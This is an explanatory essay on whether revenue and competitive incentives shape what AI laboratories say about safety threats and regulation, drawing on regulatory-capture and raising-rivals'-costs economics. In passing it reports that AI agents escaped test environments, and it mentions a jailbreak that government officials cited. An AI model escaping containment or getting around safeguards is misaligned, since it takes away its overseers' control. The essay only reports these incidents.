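# Do revenue and market incentives bias what AI companies say about safety threats and regulation?

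## The accusation, and what it means for a statement to be biased

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) take part in the public debate about how dangerous it is and what rules it needs, and their earnings depend on the outcome. Critics have said since at least 2023 that this financial interest distorts what the companies say. The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when the heads of two leading American laboratories called their own models dangerous. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Both addressed the United Nations Security Council on September 23. Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Ed Miliband, the British foreign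 secretary, told the council that countries could not ignore the two executives "because they are right". The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any new global controls.

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. Four days after the speeches, Garance Burke of the Associated Press asked what the executives had to gain, in a report that ABC News ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). She suggested political influence before the US midterm elections, and the money that the laboratories and their investors stood to make from the listings. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A position that Anthropic has held for years can't be a stunt for a November share sale, but the company's financial interest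 in that position may be just as old.

### Two accusations that point in opposite directions

Most critics say that the companies overstate the danger, and they suggest three motives. The first is advertising, since a model that could threaten humanity must be very capable, and so worth buying or investing in. The second is excluding rivals. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the large laboratories present themselves as the safest bet for investors and suppliers of computing power, and so build "a wall or a moat" against smaller firms, "using the safety as the reason" (quoted in Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled*, 2026). Others expect legislation to keep rivals out. *Frontier Labs Are Selling Garbage to Fools in Washington* (2026), by the anonymous blogger Dead Neurons, describes Amodei's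 September essay on slowing AI development as a request for permission to run a cartel. The third motive is distraction, since talk of future catastrophe may draw attention away from harms that AI does now.

The opposite accusation is that the companies understate the danger, because rules cost money, tests delay products and frightened investors pay less. A month after the Security Council speech, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the document Anthropic filed before its share sale that the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

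Some of the accusers have stakes of their own. President Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, and his adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The Associated Press noted that Trump has made deals with technology firms that tie the economy more closely to the firms' success.

Both accusations can be true of a company that says different things to different audiences, but not of the same statement. If a critic treats every warning as salesmanship and every reassurance as evasion, no evidence could count against the critic's theory. To make the accusation testable, a critic has to identify a particular interest and which way it would bias the company's statements.

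### Bias, lying and sincere error

Bias here means the difference between what a speaker says and what the same speaker would say with no financial stake. Nobody can observe what the speaker would say without that stake, so investigators have to estimate it. Their method depends on which form the bias takes.

Imagine an executive who, with no shares and no salary, would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent. She might still believe 5 percent and say 20, which is lying. Or she might believe 5 percent and give a speech in which every sentence is true but every example is a catastrophe, so that her listeners go home thinking 20. That is selective emphasis. Or years of working among people who prosper when AI looks momentous may have brought her to believe 20 percent, and she says so in good faith. The public hears much the same thing in all three cases. (An interest in avoiding rules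 would move the numbers the other way.)

The three forms of bias leave different evidence, though. A lie may leave private messages that contradict the public statement. Selective emphasis shows when someone compares a company's speeches with its filings and lobbying. Sincere belief distorted by self-interest leaves no incriminating document, so the only check is to compare the speaker's views with those of people who know about as much and have nothing to gain. This third form is probably the most common and certainly the hardest to prove.

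Someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may found a company that advertises its caution, and from then on she has a financial reason to say what she already believes. By the definition above she isn't biased, because she would say the same without the shares. A company's legal form can also require its directors to consider more than money. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against a stated public purpose, and trustees without a financial stake can elect most of the board. This structure may weaken the influence of financial incentives, but it can't show that they have none, and the description comes from a document written to sell shares.

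Suppose an investigator does establish a motive. The statement may still be true, because whether AI is dangerous depends on AI and not on who profits from saying so. What a motive changes is how much the statement is worth as testimony, and simple probability shows by how much. The odds that a danger is real, after a warning, equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio:

P(warning, if the danger is real) ÷ P(warning, if it is not)

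Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a company is four times more likely to warn of the danger when it is real than when it isn't, the warning raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31 percent. If the company would give the warning either way because warnings are profitable, the odds don't change and the reader stays at 10 percent. So a motive can make a warning uninformative. It gives no reason to go below 10 percent, though people who call a warning self-serving often talk as if it did.

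A critic needs evidence about the danger itself to get below 10 percent. The Dead Neurons post contains both kinds of argument. Its cartel charge is about motive, but the post also says that the summer's widely reported escapes of AI agents from test environments happened because a contractor had left the environments connected to the internet. If that is right, the incidents are less alarming, regardless of who profits from the alarm.

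### What the laboratories earn

AI laboratories sell access to their models. Consumers pay for subscriptions, and businesses pay for what they use. OpenAI also sells advertising and cybersecurity products. The laboratories' largest cost is computing power.

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company's amended filing, as reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That was about 47 percent more than in the second quarter. Mowshowitz had earlier given figures of $16.8 billion and 45 percent. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. Growth had been faster in the second quarter of 2026, at about 144 percent. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it bought expensive computing power at short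 notice.

OpenAI is still private and publishes less. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on anonymous sources, that the company's annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months before and about 20 percent below its own expectations. Annualized revenue, or run rate, scales a short period's revenue up to twelve months, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. Quarterly revenue is safer to compare. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies about $10 billion for OpenAI. The same article puts ChatGPT's paying users above 100 million and advertising at about 6 percent of annualized revenue. *OpenAI’s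 Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) puts OpenAI's operating loss last quarter at $13.5 billion.

OpenAI's revenue grew by about half in the quarter when it released a popular model, GPT-6, and stalled when customers disliked the next one. A mandatory test that delayed a popular model would therefore lose the company a lot of revenue, which gives it a reason to play down danger. According to Anthropic's filing, price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters, so it would benefit from a rule that drove out some of its cheaper competitors. Both companies also depend on outside capital. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share sale, while OpenAI, which plans to list in 2027, has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. Investors want to hear that the technology is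 powerful, but also that it won't lead to lawsuits or a shutdown, so it isn't obvious whether the need for capital encourages companies to exaggerate danger or play it down.

### What governments could give or take away

The idea that an industry might want regulation goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He listed four favours that industries seek from the state: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, curbs on substitute products, and price-fixing. Cash is the obvious favour to ask for, but it has to be shared with newcomers unless the industry can keep them out by controlling entry. Stigler's examples of entry control include the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk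 airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

A barrier to entry is a cost or legal requirement that newcomers must meet before they can compete. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or a law comes to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. Readers now identify this idea with Stigler, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never used the phrase “regulatory capture”. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes fast, money is concentrated in a few firms, and officials must get their expertise from the companies they oversee.

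Four kinds of government action are in play for AI. The gains and losses below are the ones that each measure's design suggests.

| Action | What it does | Likely to gain | Likely to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing or licensing | Makes developers pass tests or hold a permit before release | Large laboratories that can afford to comply; outside auditors | Small developers; large laboratories too, if tests delay their products |
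| Antitrust exemption | Lets competitors coordinate where competition law would forbid it | Laboratories inside the agreement | Customers, if prices rise or products improve more slowly; laboratories outside the agreement |
| Chip and model restrictions | Limit sales of advanced chips abroad, or the use of foreign models | US laboratories that compete with Chinese ones | Chip makers; Chinese laboratories; US firms that run cheap Chinese models |
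| Preemption | Lets a national law cancel or block state laws on the same subject | Companies that would otherwise face many different state laws | States that want stricter rules, and their residents |

Testing or licensing requirements fit Stigler's category of control over entry. Restrictions on foreign models curb substitutes, and an antitrust exemption comes close to price-fixing if the companies use it to limit what they release. Preemption instead relieves the industry of rules, so it belongs with the accusation that companies play down danger.

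An anniversary essay in ProMarket says that Stigler's most famous line is overstated. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of the theory, in which a rule may improve health or safety and still favour large firms. Proving that a drug is safe and effective is expensive, for example, and large companies can bear the cost more easily than small innovators can. On this view, showing that a safety rule has an anticompetitive effect doesn't show that its purpose is unsound.

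Stigler's own evidence is also more mixed than his slogan. He compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways wanted to hold trucks back. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where long rail hauls made trucks less of a threat to the railways. They were also looser where the roads were better, which fits ordinary public concern about road damage. The pattern was clear for four-wheel trucks but weaker for six-wheel ones. Stigler also thought that small firms have more influence in politics than in an open market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest got 3.8 percent. Anyone who uses Stigler to predict that AI rules will favour the biggest laboratories has to explain why small developers and their allies won't win similar concessions.

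### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made the distraction argument in the September report. She said the companies are more comfortable discussing unproven threats than mass surveillance, the use of AI in war or data centers' effects on the environment. She said the talk of existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) means "deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today".

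*Big bang, low bar* answers an earlier version of the complaint, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which met evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies instead point to larger and later harms, which makes the present ones look small and presents the companies as the only people able to control their creations. As evidence he cites the European Union, where officials were discussing discrimination and deepfakes until 2023. That September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up. Kayser-Bril regards the change of subject as a deliberate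 strategy, though he doubts that the executives agreed on it in a secret meeting. He thinks they more likely saw how powerful the story was and pushed ahead with it.

The argument holds only if the warnings cause the shift in attention and the shift comes at the expense of present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal links and suggests a simpler explanation for the rise in investment, that ChatGPT made people more interested in AI and more afraid of it. But the paper grants that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current harms.

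Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the second link on ordinary people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about either its immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

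The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people still rated higher than catastrophe on capability and likelihood. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

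This is decent evidence against the idea that fear of extinction displaces people's other worries, but Shoker's complaint is mostly about how executives, journalists and legislators spend their time, which is harder to divide between risks than a person's concern is. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that company-led initiatives already do much to set the priorities of AI safety, at the expense of risks such as addiction and the loss of skills. To test whether the warnings shift institutions' priorities, someone would have to track hearings, budgets and draft laws before and after them, and separate their effect from that of ChatGPT, which reached the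 public only months before the warnings of 2023.

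## How testing and licensing rules could shut out smaller competitors

Critics who say a company asks for safety rules out of self-interest, even though the rules cost money to obey, can draw on an economic theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983). The paper describes how a company can profit from a burden on its whole industry, as long as the burden is heavier for its competitors. The theory also predicts when a company will lose from a rule it asks for, so it is useful for testing the critics' claim.

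### How a company profits from a rule it has to obey

Consider a market with one large firm and several small ones that sell similar products. A new rule makes all of them pay for tests. The small firms have fewer sales over which to spread the expense, so their cost per sale goes up more. Some raise their prices, some sell less and some give up. Their customers look elsewhere, and the large firm can now sell as much as before at a higher price. It has to pay for tests too, so whether it comes out ahead depends on two changes:

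change in profit = (rise in price − rise in the firm's own average cost) × quantity sold

On this calculation, the large firm gains from raising its rivals' costs only if the price it can charge while selling the same quantity as before rises by more than its average cost (total cost divided by quantity). A price war, the more familiar way to get rid of competitors, loses money at once and pays off only if they leave and stay away. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rivals stay in the market.

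How a rule affects competition depends on the kind of cost it creates. A charge on every sale raises rivals' prices directly. Tests and audits are mostly fixed annual costs, which don't change what a rival spends to serve one more customer. They affect the market price only if they make rivals leave, stay small or never enter. So anyone who says that testing rules protect the large laboratories should be able to say which firms would drop out.

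Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. A firm with $40 billion in annual revenue, which is about OpenAI's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026, would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue on compliance. A firm with $50 million in annual revenue would spend 40 percent and probably wouldn't survive. The large firm would break even if its prices rose by 0.05 percent. If they rose by 0.1 percent, it would take in another $40 million and end up $20 million better off.

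The large firm is unlikely to recover its compliance costs by driving out one small competitor. If every customer of the $50 million firm moved to the large one, the large firm would have to keep 40 cents of each new dollar of revenue as profit to break even. The strategy works when a rule removes many small competitors, or one whose low prices kept other firms' prices down.

The $20 million is an assumption, and none of the critics quoted below estimates the cost. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, offers a rough guide. It estimates that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates models, and counts roughly five laboratories that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.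 That would give the government about $20 million a year to spend on each laboratory. A developer's own costs could be higher or lower.

If the rule exempts every firm with revenue below $500 million, the small firm pays nothing and stays in the market. The large firm still pays $20 million, which raises its average cost by 0.05 percent of revenue. Because no competitor has left, prices don't rise, so the large firm loses money on the rule.

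The exemption protects the small firm only until its revenue reaches $500 million, when the same $20 million would take 4 percent of that revenue. A firm with a 10 percent profit margin earns about $50 million just below that threshold, but after crossing it would need $700 million in revenue to make the same profit. Its owners might decide to stay small or to sell the company to a large laboratory.

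A small firm may also depend on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If a rule led the model's developer to stop releasing new versions, the firm would eventually have to pay a large laboratory for access to a closed model. Its costs would rise even if its low revenue exempted it from the rule.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Salop and Scheffman's model concerns a company's profits, while Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) examines how such rules win political support. His example was laws banning Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. The two groups never had to meet, and a politician could please both while defending the law using the Baptists' moral arguments.

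In the AI debate, the Baptists are the people who want tests because they fear a catastrophe. The large laboratories are the obvious candidates for bootleggers. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who opposes much of the proposed safety legislation, points out in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that people who sell compliance services also gain when lawmakers impose new requirements.

If Yandle is right, a safety rule will usually have some sincere supporters, so it is more useful to look at how the rule is drafted than to ask whether it has any. A bootlegger cares about details that a Baptist may not notice, such as who has to comply, who writes the test and who is allowed to carry it out. Unlike in Yandle's example, a single AI laboratory can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger.

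### Who would have to comply, and who could stop a release

The proposals that laboratories have made or accepted differ greatly on both points. In the table, "operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model, and their number is a common measure of the model's scale.

| Proposal or law | Who is covered | Can anyone block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's licensing proposal, May 2023 | Models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities"; no number | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing a licence |
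| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the full duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Frontier developers above $500 million in annual revenue | No |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | "The most capable" models; no number | No |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Developers of models that need more than 10²⁵ operations, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Yes, under several of the options it offers |
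| OpenAI's call for US-led standards, September 2026 | No threshold reported | No such power reported |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The six companies that signed | No |

### OpenAI's changing position on licences

Altman's 2023 proposal comes closest to the rule the theory describes. He told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he was a little softer, asking the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing powerful models, with internal and external tests before release. The law firm Pillsbury reported that senators from both parties liked the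 idea of an agency.

A licence for development would let an agency stop a competitor before it had built anything. Altman's threshold depended on a model's capabilities, not its developer's revenue, so a small company with a strong model would have needed permission even if it gave the model away. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months earlier and was ahead of nearly everyone. If the government had set the threshold just below GPT-4, companies trying to catch up would have faced costs and delays while OpenAI was already selling its product, and the theory's condition would probably have held. If the threshold had been far above GPT-4, the licence would have applied only to OpenAI and perhaps one or two others. Altman gave no number, so his proposal could have had either effect.

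By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind about approval before release. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be, Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology should set standards, he said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." But when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He said some policy was good, but the more he had learned about how the world works, the more he feared it could go too far. Fortune (2025) called the testimony "worlds away" from his appearance two years before.

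OpenAI's interests could explain the change. Altman told the 2025 hearing that American models were the best in the world, though not by "a huge amount of time", and that if rules held American companies back, people would use a better product from somebody else. A licensing rule raises prices only if it applies to the competitors keeping them low. If the strongest of those competitors are abroad and can still sell to the same customers, an American licence raises OpenAI's costs but does little to raise its prices.

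There are other explanations. A different party now held the White House, and Cruz's question was more or less a leading one. The other witnesses, who included executives of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD, agreed with Altman about prior approval or warned about a patchwork of rules. An executive who was following the politics, or who had sincerely come to worry about regulators, would have said much the same as Altman did in both years.

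On June 2, 2026, OpenAI again proposed compulsory testing, in a blueprint for a federal law that Khan reproduces and annotates. The most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, but CAISI could only recommend changes, not "approve or block deployments". If it missed a deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan objects that the requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and she would prefer a missed deadline to bring a limited extension. The blueprint also asks Congress to preempt state laws that regulate the same risks. Khan warns that this could remove working state rules years before the federal replacement is ready.

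OpenAI anticipated the complaint about smaller competitors, writing in its blueprint that a safety framework should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Khan replies that the audits and evaluations would still act as a "tollbooth" for a startup when it tried to join the frontier group. The burden on the startup would depend on where the threshold is set and who pays for compliance, and OpenAI leaves both open in the blueprint.

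In September, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model for government review. He said that the process is voluntary, but that "we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). He added that working closely with the safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved. The review falls under a June 2026 executive order that lets the government vet advanced models for up to a month before release if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). On September 21, OpenAI called for international technical standards under American leadership, arguing that common standards would make safety evaluations less fragmented (Mills, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

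OpenAI now favours a good deal of testing, but it no longer asks for an official who could stop a release after a bad result. Rules like that would cost OpenAI little and wouldn't keep many competitors out. Its position is therefore stronger evidence that companies resist expensive rules than that they want rules to exclude rivals.

### State laws that exempt small developers

California and New York have passed laws that large laboratories can accept. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that resemble what the companies already do became law.

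California's SB 53 defines a frontier model using the table's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. If a frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, it must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, but they must still publish a report when they release a frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold for its main duties and requires incident reports within 72 hours.

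Neither law contains the shutdown requirement that helped make SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, so controversial. Drafts of both laws required outside evaluation, but the signed versions do not. SB 53 instead requires only that developers disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory in 2026 with SB 315.

A law that requires large companies to do what they already do adds almost nothing to their average cost, so even a tiny price rise would satisfy Salop and Scheffman's condition, which seems to favour the critics. But the exemption keeps small competitors in the market, so it is hard to see what would make prices rise. A careless large company would have to spend more than a careful one, but no company with $500 million in revenue will leave the market because it has to publish a safety document.

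Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, reports that startups dispute the claim that revenue thresholds free them from higher compliance burdens. Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, concludes that lawmakers should look at what developers experience. The remaining duties in SB 53 may be part of the problem for a young company that trains very large models. Business customers may also ask small suppliers for the documents that the law requires from big ones.

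The revenue threshold can also be much lower. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, would create one category for frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and another for those with more than $500 million, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. If the duties in the lower category cost $20 million, a developer with $60 million in revenue would spend a third of it on compliance. That would fit the theory that regulation shuts out smaller competitors far better than either state law does, unless the duties amounted to only a few incident reports. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a later House text, provides for assessments by licensed outside bodies, but only for "very large" frontier developers.

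### Anthropic's request for a power to block releases

Anthropic supported the state transparency laws but later decided they weren't enough. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary policy, where requirements that mattered little could take up 95 percent of the compliance effort. He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that turned out to be very good at finding weaknesses in software.

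He now wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would test models above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described the proposal as "far beyond anything currently under serious consideration in Washington" and predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

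In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller argues that only "deep-pocketed companies such as Anthropic" could afford independent testing, and that a ten-person startup couldn't staff a complicated compliance program. He compares the proposal to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones. This would be a fair description of how a rule can raise rivals' costs if the rule applied to everyone.

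Miller doesn't mention the thresholds, though, and they undermine his main example. The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would exempt a ten-person startup unless it trained a very large model and also either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on research. Anthropic had earlier stated the principle behind this in a post about SB 53, which said that requirements "should apply only to established frontier developers building the most capable models". On this view, the rules mainly burden the companies asking for them.

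This reply is strong, but it doesn't fully cover startups near the top of the market. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state government relations, told WIRED that "It’s hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold" of $500 million in revenue. WIRED responded that a handful of promising startups arguably could, because competing at the frontier now takes billions of dollars. The spending test in Anthropic's framework would make it more likely that the rules apply to such startups, because it can include a company that has raised a lot of money but sold almost nothing. These are also the newcomers that Anthropic has most reason to fear. A large firm can gain from deterring even one of them, because it needs only a small price rise to benefit.

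Compliance costs of $20 million probably wouldn't deter a company with a $1 billion research budget, since they would take up only 2 percent of it. Mills notes that the price and scarcity of advanced chips already keep most startups out before compliance becomes a factor. Delay is a more serious threat to smaller competitors. A large laboratory loses more in sales during a month's wait, but it can sell its older models in the meantime, while a startup with a single model has no older ones to sell.

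The power to block releases could hurt Anthropic as much as any other company. Two days after Amodei published his essay, the government issued an export-control order that cut off non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. FGS Global (2026), a consultancy, reported that officials cited a jailbreak, or a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and said the same standard, applied to the whole industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The models were still offline two weeks after the order.

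The episode makes it harder to believe that Anthropic wants a blocking power mainly to hurt competitors, since the company with the most capable models is the most likely to trigger it. Anthropic objected as soon as the government used such a power on it. That objection is consistent with the proposal, though a cynic could see it as self-interest. The framework would let an agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe. It also includes an optional safeguard that would require the agency to go to court first.

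The critics' case is strongest for open-weight models. Ng complains in his letter that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden competitors, "including open source/open weights models". He also says that he strongly favours open source, and that he would rather argue about what a policy does than guess at anyone's motives. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could in extreme cases require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use. Anthropic can do that because its models run on computers it controls or supervises, but a company that has published a model's weights can't recall them. A large developer that risked such an order might decide not to publish its weights at all, and the small firms that build on its models would pay more for a replacement, perhaps to Anthropic.

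The revenue threshold doesn't protect those firms, because the rule affects them through their supplier. Whether Anthropic would gain depends on how many good open-weight models come from developers below the thresholds or outside American jurisdiction. If there are plenty, customers can switch to them and prices won't rise. Either way, the rule could be justified on safety grounds.

### Auditors and the people who write the tests

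The most recent commitments aren't law. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the companies agreed to: monitoring their models for dangerous abilities, having an internal team check the monitoring, hiring an independent outsider to assess it, and making a board committee responsible for fixing what goes wrong. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

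In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord doesn't meet the theory's condition because it imposes costs on the companies that signed but not on competitors that didn't. If the signatories have a commercial motive, it is more likely the hope that a voluntary promise will delay a compulsory rule.

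This could change if the promises become requirements for everyone. The six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If the companies based a test on methods they already use, passing it would cost them almost nothing, but a newcomer that had built its systems differently would have to redo the work. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, makes this objection to calls for common safety standards. Mills quotes him as saying that they would let "market-dominant" laboratories "define the rules and safety standards" for the industry. Gomez competes with those laboratories, so he also has a stake.

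Khan reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's blueprint. The blueprint would have CAISI develop its measurements with the laboratories and rely partly on data they supply. In her view, this gives the industry more lasting influence than the wording of any statute, because whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. Some cooperation is unavoidable, since most of the expertise is inside the companies. She recommends that the government publish the methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final decision for itself. The existing federal review falls short of that. Axios reported in September that the White House doesn't plan to publish its framework, so a company outside the process can't see what requirements it would have to meet.

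Exempting small firms would help them less here than under a testing law. Even if the law exempted a startup, a government department or a large customer could refuse to buy from a company that hadn't passed the common test. The theory's condition would then be easy to meet, because the established firms' costs would barely rise. It hasn't been met yet, because the companies' first minimum standards aren't due until the end of January and will bind only those companies.

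Auditors have commercial interests too. Desai (2026), who runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance services, criticizes what the headline of *Schellman CEO* calls a "giant loophole" in the White House deal. She may be right, but stricter rules about who can audit would probably bring her company business. A laboratory that chooses and pays its own auditor has the opposite temptation, to look for a lenient one. Anthropic's framework suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, with pooled funding so that no evaluator depends on a single client. Khan asks why private auditors are needed when there are only about five laboratories. Government staff could do the work, which might be quicker to arrange and would avoid having the audited company pay the auditor.

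## What happened when other industries asked to be regulated

Salop and Scheffman worked out when a company could profit from a burden on its whole industry. People who study whether companies have historically asked for rules for that reason often fail to distinguish evidence that a rule left large firms better off than small ones from evidence that the large firms sought the rule for that advantage. Large firms can benefit from a safety rule they fought, and a firm can back a rule to hurt its rivals but fail to hurt them.

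### What counts as proof

Stigler wrote in 1975 that "the truly intended effects" of a rule "should be deduced from the actual effects". Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, treat that line as an example of what has gone wrong with research on capture. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners will nearly always find some.

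Carpenter and Moss, who both teach at Harvard, define capture as regulation being "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and toward the industry's interest, by the industry's own intent and action. They want anyone who alleges it to provide three things:

1. an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone else to prove it wrong;
2. a shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's;
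3. deliberate action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A motive doesn't prove that a firm captured its regulator, since almost every regulated firm has one. A benefit doesn't prove it either, because it may come from coincidence, an official's mistake or a rule that also serves the public. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. His letter doesn't prove that the railroads captured the commission, though scholars have quoted it as proof ever since. Carpenter and Moss point out that it contains only a prediction by an interested party, and no evidence of what the commission did.

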